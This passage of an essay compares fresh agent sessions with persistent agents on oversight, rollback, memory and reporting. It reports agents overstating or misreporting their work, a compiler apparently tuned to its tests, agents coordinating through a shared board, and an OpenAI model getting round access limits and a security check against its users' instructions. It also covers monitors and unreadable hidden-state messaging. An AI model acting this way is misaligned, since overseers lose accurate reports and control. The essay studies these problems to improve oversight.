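| Gets round obstacles | Yes, within limits: Carlini's instances fixed hundreds of failures, but they needed a new test from him to get past the kernel | Yes, within limits: one six-day agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then stuck to the next |
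| Follows an edited goal file | Probably from the next session, unless other files still contain the old goal | Only after it rereads the file or gets a message, and its history still contains the old goal |
| Continues with a new model | Probably, since different models have taken over half-finished coding tasks | Also possible, if the new model can read the history |
| Returns to the old aim without notes | It shouldn't, if the aim was only in the notes | Probably, until someone deletes its history too |

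The second test shows the clearest difference, but even that difference depends on the harness. If the harness has the agent reread its instructions every turn, as Codex did for Kirgis and colleagues, a continuous agent will at least see an edited goal immediately. If someone deletes a continuous agent's history as well as its notes, the result is a new instance of the same model.

The old aim might return in the fourth test because of a folder called "data_saving" or a code test written to measure the 20 per cent gain, so the researchers should repeat the fourth test with a clean copy of the code. The aim might also return because it is the obvious thing to study with those materials, in which case a good human researcher would choose it too. To check for this, the researchers should also repeat the fourth test with a different model. If only the original model goes back to the old aim,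 its weights are the most likely source.

### What a memory reset leaves in place

All 300 sessions of the study run on the same weights unless someone changes the model. Any disposition from training, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's habit of wrapping up too soon, is therefore present at the start of every session, even without notes or contact between instances.

A model's dispositions can also override the notes. In Schwartz's calculation, Claude kept going back to textbook conventions even though the notes already contained the right one, so there was no error in the notes to correct.

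Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument about hidden plans doesn't cover tendencies. A plan such as "leave the weak results out of the paper in session 290" depends on a decision made at a particular time, so it has to be stored somewhere until then. If the researchers delete the notes, they delete the plan. But a tendency to leave out weak results whenever a draft looks unimpressive doesn't have to be stored in the record, because sessions 1 and 290 both run instances of the same model. Such a tendency may even recreate a deleted plan, since a new instance that sees the same draft may well make the same decision.

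A rare tendency can matter over a long project. Suppose that in each session there is a 1 per cent chance that the instance makes a test easier to pass, and that the sessions are independent. The chance that this happens at least once in 300 sessions is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The easier test stays in the repository and later sessions use it in good faith, so no instance has to remember making it easier. The same would be true of a continuous agent, so this is no reason to prefer one. A reset can clear an old plan or a mistaken belief that an agent has built up, but people have to deal with the model's dispositions by retraining it, replacing it or checking its work.

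Checking with more copies of the same model doesn't help much. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent could act only when, for example, ten instances of its model recommend the same plan. If each instance independently made a given mistake 10 per cent of the time, all ten would make it once in ten billion cases. But if the mistake comes from a disposition that every copy shares, and the same tenth of situations trigger it in all of them, all ten will make it 10 per cent of the time.

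This is why Drexler's proposal depends on diverse models as well as separate roles. If one model proposes, criticises and carries out the plans, its dispositions affect every stage. Models from different developers are less likely to share a particular weakness, but they learn from much of the same text, and even the three companies' models in Schwartz's project made a few of the same errors.

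## What can an overseer see and change under each arrangement?

If all the sessions in a project share a model's weaknesses, somebody outside them has to inspect the work and correct it. In the invented study, one of the two researchers does this. She can't read everything, because 60 million tokens over 90 days comes to about 1,000 pages a day. In the compiler project, Carlini's instances wrote 140 million tokens in two weeks, or about 15,000 pages a day. An overseer therefore needs to be able to find things quickly and change them safely.

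The table covers the case where the persistent agent keeps its own memory and the harness logs its actions. A persistent agent may also store its code in a repository, so the two arrangements differ mainly in where they keep findings, plans and reasons.

| Operation | Fresh sessions with a project record | Persistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read the current state | Open the code, results, notes and task list | Ask the agent, or open its memory files and log |
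| See what changed | Compare any two saved versions line by line | Compare versions of the memory if the system saves them, or read the log |
| Undo a step | Reverse one commit, then check the work that relied on it | Edit the memory or restore an earlier copy, which may also remove later findings |
| Change the goal | Edit the task file before the next session | Send a message, although the old goal stays in the history |
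| Replace the worker | Start the next session with another model | Transfer the memory to a new model, if it can read all of it |
| Stop between steps | Don't start the next session | Pause the harness, possibly in the middle of a task |
| Reconstruct events | Combine commits, test results and session logs | Read one log in order |

### Commits as stopping points

Git can show a *diff*, a list of every line added or removed between two versions of the files. It can also *revert* a commit by adding a new commit that reverses the old one. A team can set up the repository to reject any commit that fails certain tests. With these features, a reviewer can accept or reject months of work one piece at a time.

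Mishra-Sharma recommends telling the agent to commit after every meaningful unit of work, run the tests before each commit, and never commit code that breaks a passing test. If the researcher in the invented study spends ten minutes reviewing the diff from each session, the 300 reviews take 50 hours, or about 33 minutes a day, which is feasible alongside other work.

Mishra-Sharma also learned a surprising amount of the physics behind his cosmology program by following the commits and looking up what he didn't recognise. He writes that the log "reads like lab notes from a fast, hyper-literal postdoc." An overseer who learns this way can ask better questions as the project goes on. But this learning doesn't replace expertise, as the hours Claude lost on simple bugs showed.

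A commit is a good point for a reviewer to stop the work, but only if the harness waits for her review, and Carlini's loop didn't. He warns that people can easily see tests pass and assume the job is done, when it rarely is. He used to look for security holes in companies' software, and he worries about programmers releasing code they have never checked.

Waiting for approval after every session would greatly slow the study. The researchers could require approval only for commits that change the tests, the task file or a main conclusion. If one session in ten makes such a change, the study pauses about 30 times.

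### Undoing a step

Reverting a commit removes one change and leaves later work in place, as long as that work doesn't depend on the removed lines. Git doesn't record which conclusions someone drew from the change, so a person or an instance has to look for them. Correcting an agent's memory poses the same problem. Ding and colleagues warn that summaries, skills and commitments based on an outdated fact can remain after the fact itself is corrected.

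An overseer might tell a persistent agent to ignore everything it learned after a certain point. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. Agents read long series of conversations or documents, then had to answer questions as if everything after an earlier point had never happened. The table gives the range of scores for three models on two sets of questions.

| Method | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
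|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to go back, leave its memory unchanged | 0.9–2.8% | 0–1.2% |
| Put the whole history in the prompt, tell the model to ignore the later part | 13.5–20.6% | 14.9–24.7% |
| Search the memory for relevant passages | 19.4–28.9% | 31.0–35.5% |
| Restore a saved copy of the earlier memory | 31.3–38.5% | 44.6–55.1% |

Restoring the memory worked best for all three models, but they still answered many questions wrongly. One likely reason is that the system had to find the right copy from a description such as "go back to when this was true". Its first choice was right only 20.5 per cent of the time on LoCoMo and 33.4 per cent on MemoryAgentBench. A researcher who knows which commit she wants doesn't have this problem. The models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at ignoring what they have read.

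Su and colleagues' system deletes all later copies when it restores an earlier one. If the researcher used it to remove a mistake from week two, the agent would lose everything it had learned since. Git can also discard later work, but a revert is usually better because it keeps that work and leaves the mistake in the history, where people can study it.

Reverting files or restoring memory can't unsend an email or recover money spent on computing. Ding and colleagues therefore distinguish between restoring a stored fact, making up for a half-finished task and undoing an effect in the outside world. Of the 435 works in their survey, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 offered any form of rollback, and even fewer offered a way to undo outside effects.

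Limiting an agent's access is safer. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, the tokens that give access to outside systems stay outside the container where Claude's code runs. This protection works equally well with one long-lived agent or many short sessions.

### Replacing the worker and stopping the work

In the invented study, the researcher could run session 181 on another company's model without moving any files. To replace a persistent agent, the researcher would have to give the new one the old agent's memory, and any encrypted part may be unusable. Even if the transfer works, it can pass on the mistaken beliefs that led the researcher to replace the agent.

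Both arrangements stop when the harness stops calling the model, but they may leave the project in different conditions. After a session that ended properly, the last commit has passed its tests, the notes are up to date and nothing is half done. A continuous agent stopped mid-task may leave partly edited files and a plan that exists only in its context window. Before a planned pause, the researcher can avoid this by asking the agent to commit its work and write a status note. An emergency stop can interrupt a short session too, but it leaves her at most a few hours of unfinished work to sort out.

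### Reconstructing what happened

Commits show what an instance changed but not everything it read or considered. A session log can supply much of what is missing if researchers can match it to the right version of the files. Carlini's script did this by naming each log after the commit that was current when the session began. Saved versions also let researchers measure progress afterwards. When the cosmology program was finished, Mishra-Sharma asked Claude to reconstruct how the program's accuracy had changed during development, and Claude produced a graph with the main stages marked.

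The first version of Anthropic's Managed Agents lacked a good log, so engineers could not tell from outside whether a problem came from a fault in the harness, a lost network message or a failed container. To find the cause, an engineer had to open the container, which often also held a customer's data. The later design has an append-only log, so the harness can add events but not change old ones.

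An append-only log would help an overseer under either arrangement. It has to exist before anything goes wrong, because nobody can recover reasons the system never recorded. Ding and colleagues found that only 88 of the 435 works they reviewed dealt with auditing how an agent had used its stored information.

### The case for one continuous agent

A persistent agent has a single history, and if the log is complete, its overseer can follow a decision from the first suggestion to the result. She doesn't have to piece together 300 session logs or work out which of 16 parallel instances overwrote another's repair.

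She can also ask a single agent for its reasons. An agent that rejected a setting this morning may still have the whole discussion in its context window, including a doubt it left out of the notes. A fresh instance can only read what the earlier one wrote. This advantage shrinks as the harness compacts the history. The agent may then give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision, so the researcher should check important answers against the log.

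After two months with one agent, an overseer may know that it overstates small gains or gives up too early on slow experiments. But she would also learn many of these habits from a series of short sessions, since they come from the model's weights. A persistent agent's memory also keeps changing, which makes its past behaviour a less reliable guide to its future behaviour.

The strongest argument for a persistent agent may be that fewer jobs are forgotten when work passes from one worker to another. Replacing the temporary value in the Bun port was one job forgotten this way. With a single agent, the researcher would at least know which agent to ask about unfinished work, although compaction could make that agent forget it too. A project with short sessions needs a list of open jobs and a person who checks that each one gets done.

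### Memory that nobody reviews

The longer an agent keeps its own memory, the more its behaviour can depend on text that its overseer has never read. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) examines this problem. Episodic memory is an agent's memory of events it took part in. In the invented study, "the runs collapsed in session 40" is an episodic memory, while knowing what a learning rate does is general knowledge.

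DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, sees four main risks:

- An agent can keep up a more complicated deception if it remembers both what it did and what it reported.
- It may retain private information that its users want it to forget.
- It may use a memory in unexpected ways. A household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from the flat next door might later walk in and take some, because it didn't understand that the owner had asked first.
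- It may learn when safety checks take place and what they cover.

As an example of the last risk, an agent in a research project might learn that the researchers read its summary every Friday but never open the test files.

On deception, DeChant cites an experiment in which researchers pressured GPT-4 to do something illegal in a simulation. The model deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. But a scratchpad within one run is very different from a memory built up over months, so this is weak evidence about persistent agents. DeChant also says many of the risks had not yet appeared in deployed systems.

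He thinks memory could make agents safer too. People can't watch everything a long-running agent does, so they will need its memory to monitor it and explain its actions. They could also check whether someone had used the agent for a forbidden purpose, or choose which memories should guide its later plans. He also says that an agent's own past may be the easiest information to keep from it. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, but its past is stored only where its developers put it. Fresh sessions limit this information by default, because each one gets only what the files and prompt contain about earlier work.

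DeChant proposes four principles:

1. Users can interpret the agent's memories.
2. Users can add or delete memories.
3. Users can separate the memories from the rest of the system.
4. The agent can't edit its memories once it has formed them.

A repository of plain text does well on the first three. It doesn't meet the fourth, because instances constantly rewrite notes and code. Git keeps the earlier versions, as long as the instances don't have permission to rewrite the history. That is a weaker protection than DeChant wants, but it lets people see a suspicious edit and reverse it.

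A persistent agent's private memory can be almost as easy to inspect and correct as a shared repository. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, memories are files that developers can export, and a log records which agent and session each one came from. Developers can also restore earlier versions or remove content from the history. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* adds that every change creates a permanent version and that people can edit memories directly.

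People are still less likely to read the agent's memory than the results and code. Researchers open the results and code for their own work and may notice a mistake while using them. They would open the memory only to check on the agent, which a busy researcher can easily put off. If the memory contains findings that matter to the study, the simplest remedy is to move them into the shared notes.

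### When each step looks acceptable

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports problems with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it. OpenAI's tests before internal use had not revealed this behavior, so the company paused access.

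In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its users had told it to post results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub. The model got past the limits on outside access and submitted its results there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cite it.

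Many safety controls block forbidden actions or ask the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI found that this wasn't enough, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to a result that nobody would have approved. In another case, the model said in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was avoiding a security check. The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* reported that the model hadn't mentioned what it was attempting, but OpenAI's account is first-hand and so more likely to be right. If so, someone reading the whole session could have found the evidence.

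OpenAI used the incidents to build new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better in long sessions, where its models had done worse. A new monitor reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity and restored limited access.

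These results are encouraging, but OpenAI gives no figures for the replays, assessed the results itself, and notes that the model may not repeat an action in a replay. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed close monitoring of internal use alongside sandboxes (restricted environments) for models still in research.

#### Does this apply to short sessions?

Dividing the work into short sessions doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI's model took about an hour to get past the restrictions in the contest, so an afternoon is long enough for a model to do serious harm. A sequence can also run across many sessions. Suppose that in the invented study:

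- session 60 adds an option to skip the slowest tests during quick trials
- session 110 makes this option the default to save money
- session 170 reports a main result from a run that used the default.

Each change has a sensible reason, and no instance needs to have planned the outcome. But the study now has a main result that never went through some of its tests. A monitor that reads one session at a time would probably find nothing wrong.

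Ding and colleagues point out that a system that resets after each task is much easier to check, because a designer needs to consider only the current prompt and the actions it permits. Sessions that share a repository have only part of this advantage. Checking the prompt and permissions of session 170 isn't enough, because the session also depends on what sessions 60 and 110 wrote.

A repository makes the longer sequence easier to examine. Every Friday, the researcher can compare the current files with those of a month earlier, starting with the tests, the scoring program and the task file. The diff would show that every run used all the tests a month ago and that most runs now skip some. An AI monitor could make the same comparison every day and stop the harness from starting another session until someone had looked at the change. The monitor should also read the session logs, because commits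 don't record what an instance does outside the repository.

A persistent agent's log also contains the whole sequence, and OpenAI's monitor is designed to read such a history. But after a month, the history is too long for any context window, so the monitor has to search it or use summaries. The monitor might work better if it combined the log with file diffs, whichever arrangement the researchers use.

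### A wrong assumption in week two

Suppose in session 30, on day nine, an instance writes the program that scores the small language models. To save time, the instance has the program test them only on sums of numbers with up to three digits, and writes that these are "representative of the full test". This is wrong because some versions of the new training method do worse on short numbers but better on long ones. The tests of the cosmology program had a similar gap for a while.

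Over the next 90 sessions, the study uses this score to choose between versions of the method and drops four, including two that would have done best on longer numbers. The automatic tests all pass because they check whether the program adds up the scores correctly, not whether it uses the right questions.

#### With fresh sessions and a repository

The researcher has her best chance of finding the mistake on day nine, when the diff contains both the three-digit limit and the claim that it doesn't matter. If she misses it, a later instance might question the claim, since that instance had no part in the shortcut. But it might also accept the claim, because nothing marks it as a guess. Suppose nobody notices until session 120, on day 36, when the researcher tries some longer sums herself and gets a surprising result.

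She can ask git which commit added the three-digit limit, and it leads her to session 30. Reverting that commit would be a mistake, because it would remove the whole scoring program. Instead, the repair takes several steps:

1. An instance adds longer numbers to the scoring program, and a required test that fails if anyone leaves them out again.
2. Another instance lists every result since session 30 that used the old score.
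3. It scores the saved models again, including the four dropped versions.
4. The researcher marks the affected conclusions as doubtful until the new scores arrive, and changes the task file so that the next sessions don't build on them.

If the list contains 40 models and each takes 15 minutes to score, the third step needs ten hours of computing. If earlier sessions deleted the models, they have to be retrained, which could take weeks. The repository makes the affected work easier to find, but it can't restore files that nobody saved.

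#### With a persistent agent

On day nine, a persistent agent may have a better chance of correcting itself than a fresh instance, which would have only the confidently worded note. The persistent agent still has the whole discussion in its context window, including its decision to use three-digit sums for speed. If the researcher asks what shortcuts it has taken, it can probably tell her.

By day 36, the agent has produced another 18 million tokens. If the harness compacts the agent's history every 100,000 tokens, that makes 180 compactions, and the summaries may no longer include the reason for the three-digit limit. The agent would then know only that four versions scored badly. Asking it about its assumptions might not reveal the mistake, so the researcher is again more likely to find it by testing longer sums herself.

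The agent also works with code and result files, so it can correct the scoring program and score the saved models again. Its memory is harder to repair because it may contain dozens of conclusions that depend on the old score without mentioning it, such as a general belief that mixing easy and hard examples doesn't work. Telling the agent about the mistake corrects the original fact but may leave these conclusions in place. Restoring the memory from day eight removes them all, but also removes four weeks of valid findings.

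A more careful repair would use a fresh instance to search the log for conclusions based on the score, remove or correct them, and write a new summary from the original results. The researcher could then check the summary and start a new agent from it. This would preserve the valid findings but lose the unbroken history that was the main reason for using a persistent agent.

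## How can written records mislead the people who rely on them?

The faulty scoring program in the invented study stayed in use for 27 days because a note called its three-digit sums "representative of the full test". The note was easy to find and read, but it misled everyone who relied on it. A project record can also be too long to read, leave out what an overseer needs, or carry one session's error into all later sessions. A persistent agent has most of these problems too, because people know its work mainly through the code and reports it writes.

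### More code than anyone can read

Carlini's instances produced a compiler of 100,000 lines in two weeks. Assume that an expert who wants to notice mistakes can read 300 lines an hour. Reading the code once then takes

100,000 / 300 ≈ 333 hours,

or more than eight 40-hour weeks. The compiler grew by about 7,100 lines a day, so a reader would have needed almost 24 hours a day to keep up. Even this leaves out all the code that instances wrote and later replaced.

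Reading a sample is quicker but easily misses rare faults. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) counts 351 source files and calculates that if each had a 99 per cent chance of being correct, there would be a 2.9 per cent chance that all of them were. Three or four files would be faulty on average, but a reviewer who read 35 files at random would have a 70 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that faults are independent, and real faults aren't.

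Tests can cover far more code than a reader can, but they check only what their authors thought of. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, found several design choices that seemed intended to pass the tests rather than to handle C programs in general. skybrian-links' *The Claude C compiler* (2026), a page of excerpts from his review, includes his examples:

- The optimiser rereads finished assembly text instead of working on an internal representation of the program.
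- The parser, which works out the structure of the source code, recovers poorly from errors and gets some unusual cases wrong.
- The compiler apparently doesn't read system headers, the files that describe a computer's standard functions. It has the definitions its tests need built in.

Lattner considers the last of these the big problem. The tests can't reveal it, because the compiler already has every definition they use. He concluded that the compiler wouldn't generalise well beyond its tests, and its list of reported bugs seemed to confirm this. The compiler's 99 per cent pass rate on most test suites was accurate but a poor guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar program.

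An overseer with 40 hours can read about 12,000 lines, or 12 per cent of the compiler. She should probably spend that time on the tests, the connections between the main parts, and any code that treats particular inputs as special cases. She can also keep some tests hidden from the instances. Lattner expects engineers at his own company to understand AI-written code as deeply as code they wrote by hand. An engineer who reads for 20 hours a week can do this for about 6,000 lines a week, so Lattner's rule limits how much code the agents can add.

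A persistent agent can write code just as fast, so it would create the same problem.

### Agents that praise their own work

An overseer who can't read all the code has to rely on summaries, and agents often write the summaries of their own work. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that agents asked to judge their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could easily see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where there is no definitive test for whether a page looks good.

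The engineer who ran these experiments found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work. However, the evaluator wasn't sceptical at first. In early runs it found real problems, reasoned that they didn't matter, and approved the work. It also tested the obvious features and missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before its grades were reasonable. The final version still missed small layout faults and bugs in features it hadn't tested thoroughly.

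The engineer also asked both a single agent and the full harness, which had a planner and an evaluator, to build a video-game maker. The single agent's program looked roughly right at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a game the engineer could play, at more than 20 times the cost. Each was run only once, and the planner may account for some of the difference. With a later model, Opus 4.6, the evaluator was sometimes a waste of money because the model could do the task reliably without it. The evaluator still helped with work at the limit of the model's abilities, where a long research project is likely to need it.

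The agent whose work the evaluator graded ran as one continuous session, so persistence is no protection against this bias.

### Reports that claim too much

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and found 16,118 episodes where a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. In 22.6 per cent of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. The rate of problems fell over time, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. These figures leave out false reports that the developer believed.

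Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, avoided that gap by sampling 435 reports whether or not anyone had complained. They compared each report with the log of the work and found that 162, or 37 per cent, contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 contained three or more. At the 37 per cent rate, about 112 of the 300 reports in the invented study would contain at least one such claim. The sessions came from developers with public repositories who had agreed to share their logs, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

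Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Some claims belong to more than one category.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests, sent its work to the wrong repository and reported "Done" |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent saw that a tool had checked 236 files, and reported "All clean" without seeing whether the tool had found errors |
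| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | An agent presented one possible cause of missing sound as the established cause |
| Evidence about something else | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was running and healthy, but the health check was for an older version |

In several of these examples, the agent had done real work. The 225 tests did pass, so a reviewer who checked only them would have accepted the report.

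Yang and colleagues recommend putting the evidence next to each claim, with the version checked, the conditions of the check and anything still untested. In one case, an agent tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated client, then assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. A better report would have given the result of the limited test and said that the plugin was untested in the real program. Nobody has yet tested whether such reports lead people to make better decisions.

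Software can make some of these comparisons. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that breaks a report into separate claims and checks each one against the log. It found 87 per cent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 per cent of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to look for such claims, it found 60 per cent, and 79 per cent of its alarms were correct. They warn that training agents to satisfy an imperfect detector may teach them to evade it.

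A persistent agent's reports need the same checks, and its log makes them possible as long as the harness saves it in full.

### Accurate reports that leave things out

A report with no false claims can still omit what an overseer needs to know. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at four points in each of 37 coding tasks. They used a model to write questions about what had happened, such as which attempts had failed and what risks remained. The table shows how well different readers answered 4,799 of these questions.

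| Source of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| A reader with the agent's reports and the user's instructions | 52.0% |
| A reader with everything the terminal displayed | 73.6% |
| A reader with the full record of the session | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked directly | 93.6% |

In one session, the agent noticed that changing a password could, under certain conditions, cause a server error on the user's other device. Its progress reports didn't explain those conditions, so a reader couldn't have known what to test.

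The gap was nearly as large after successful work. For 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the repair, readers of the final reports scored 35 percentage points lower than readers of the full record. Those sessions had ended with an explicit assessment of the remaining risks, so asking an agent to list risks isn't enough to close the gap.

The most common fault in the reports was mentioning something without enough detail to be useful. When Xu and colleagues added another mention without detail, readers did no better. Adding evidence from the session improved scores by about 19 percentage points, but they could see the correct answers when they chose that evidence. An ordinary report writer wouldn't know which details a reader will need. Rewriting the reports at the same length, with access to the full record, improved scores by only about eight points.

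The last row of the table supports one advantage of a persistent agent, which is that it stays available for questions. But a separate reader with the full record did almost as well, so a project with short sessions can get most of the benefit by saving its logs and having a fresh instance answer questions from them. Either way, the overseer has to think of the question. The scores also come from single repairs, and both would probably be lower in a project whose record doesn't fit in one context window.

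### Errors that later sessions inherit

In one of the sessions Yang and colleagues studied, a project had six pending jobs and the agent added four, but it wrote in the project's status file that there were 14. When the user asked how six had become 14, the agent recounted and corrected the figure to ten. Without that question, the agent in the next session would have started from the wrong number and had no reason to recount.

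A simple model shows how such errors can build up. Suppose each session adds an average of *e* wrong statements to the record, and in every later session there is a probability *q* that someone finds and removes any given one. The number of wrong statements eventually settles at about

*e* / *q*.

Suppose 37 per cent of sessions each add one wrong statement to the record, and each wrong statement has a 2 per cent chance of being corrected in any given session. A wrong statement then lasts 50 sessions on average, and the record ends up with about 19 of them. Raising the chance of correction to 10 per cent reduces this to about four. In a record of 200 statements, that means rechecking 20 per session instead of four, assuming a recheck always reveals an error.

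The result is probably optimistic, because a session that relies on a wrong statement may record further errors based on it. Nobody seems to have measured how far false reports spread through a real project, and Yang and colleagues list this as future work. Tang and colleagues found that problems tended to persist across neighbouring sessions in the same repository. Inherited notes could be one cause, but those sessions may also have shared a developer, a model and difficult code.

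A note should therefore show whether its author tested, inferred or guessed the statement, and identify the run or commit that supports it. If that code later changes, the harness can flag the note for another check. Some sessions can also be used only to test a random sample of old notes. In the invented study, labelling the three-digit limit with something such as "guess, made to save time" would have given the researcher a reason to check it before dropping four versions of the method.

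A persistent agent passes on errors in the same way when it compacts its history.

### Code that gets worse as it grows

Each session inherits the code as well as the notes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents keep extending their own programs, using 36 problems with a total of 196 stages. In one problem, an agent first builds a tool for searching Python files, then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, more complex searches, automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that wrote the first version for Python alone may have to rebuild much of it later.

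The agents started each stage in a fresh session with the existing files and the new requirements, but without the earlier conversation. They never saw the tests. None of the 15 models solved every stage of any problem, and the best, GPT 5.5, fully solved 14.8 per cent of the stages.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decay. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They give each function *f* a mass of

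CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*),

where CC, its cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function, and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with five paths and 25 lines has a mass of 25, and one with 20 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 200. A program with eight of the first kind and one of the second has an erosion of 200/400, or 50 per cent.

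The table compares the agents' code with 473 Python repositories, most of whose code people wrote.

| | Agents | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

In one problem, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, as the model kept adding near-identical branches instead of moving the shared logic into a separate function. The comparison with decay in human projects is loose, because a stage adds a whole feature while a commit may change only a few lines, but the rise in decay in the agents' own code doesn't depend on that comparison.

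Tests may not reveal this kind of decay, because a tangled program can still give the right answers. But the decay makes the repository less useful as a record, since an overseer or a new instance must understand the 240-line function to change it safely. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem, though later stages may have been harder.

Asking for cleaner code improved its quality at the start but generally didn't stop it from getting worse. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it fully solved fell from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. With this prompt, only GPT 5.4 had better code at the end than at the start.

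A more promising remedy is to schedule sessions that only simplify existing code, as Carlini did when he assigned an instance to merge duplicate code. A harness could measure erosion after every commit and start a clean-up session when it gets too high. The overseer would still need to read some of the resulting code, because an instance can lower the erosion score by cutting one long function into many confusing small ones. Orlanski and colleagues didn't test clean-up sessions.

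They also didn't test a continuous agent, so their results can't show whether remembering the reasons for a design would slow the decay. It might help while those reasons remain in the context window. However, changing the prompt greatly affected code quality even though the sessions still had no memory of earlier conversations. This suggests that much of the problem comes from the model's habits, which a persistent agent would share.

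### Messages between sessions

Sessions can pass messages to each other through anything they can all read and write. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated through a shared message board.

Someone who reviews one session at a time can miss coordination between sessions, because each log may contain only part of the exchange. The reviewer also needs to read the shared files as a whole and compare the sessions that used them. A single persistent agent has one log to review, but several that share a store create the same difficulty.

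### Records that people can't read

So far, people could read the record if they had time. But developers have a reason to replace some of the text. To send a message, an agent has to turn its internal state into words, and the agent receiving it has to process those words before it can continue. This takes time and may lose information.

Zou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems*, built RecursiveMAS, a system whose agents exchange *hidden states* instead of text. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers a model computes before it chooses its next word. A small trained connection converts one model's numbers into a form the next model can use. The agents can repeat this exchange for several rounds, and only the last agent writes text, at the end of the final round.

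Zou and colleagues compared this with the same arrangement of agents exchanging text. The advantage grew with each round.

| Rounds | Gain in accuracy | Speed | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 points | 1.2 times as fast | 34.6% |
| 2 | 6.0 points | 1.9 times as fast | 65.5% |
| 3 | 7.2 points | 2.4 times as fast | 75.6% |

The paper's headline figure is an average relative gain of 8.3 per cent over the strongest alternative on each of six tests. In percentage points, the average gain was about 5.7. On one mathematics test, accuracy rose from 73.3 to 86.7 per cent, a gain of 13.4 percentage points, or 18 per cent in relative terms.

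These savings are substantial, though the models were small and the tasks were mostly separate questions with known answers. The experiments don't show that hidden states could sustain a research project for months. But if the method works on longer tasks, a team that insists on text will pay for more tokens and wait longer for results, so competition may push teams to give up text.

An overseer can't read a hidden state the way she reads a note. Git can record that the numbers in it changed, but not what the change means. She would also struggle to delete a mistaken belief, because she wouldn't know which numbers held it. Replacing a model would be harder, because the connections in RecursiveMAS fit particular models and a new model would probably need new connections.

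A persistent agent may be more exposed to this problem than a project with a shared repository. Only the agent has to understand its private memory, so its developer could store that memory as hidden states without stopping anyone else's work. Colleagues and other companies' models have to be able to read a shared repository, so its owners have a practical reason to keep it in text.

The simplest safeguard is to let agents exchange hidden states within a session but require everything a later session relies on to be in text. The researchers in the invented study could check this by occasionally swapping in another developer's model, as in the earlier test of where a project's goal comes from. If the new model can't continue the work, the text may be incomplete.
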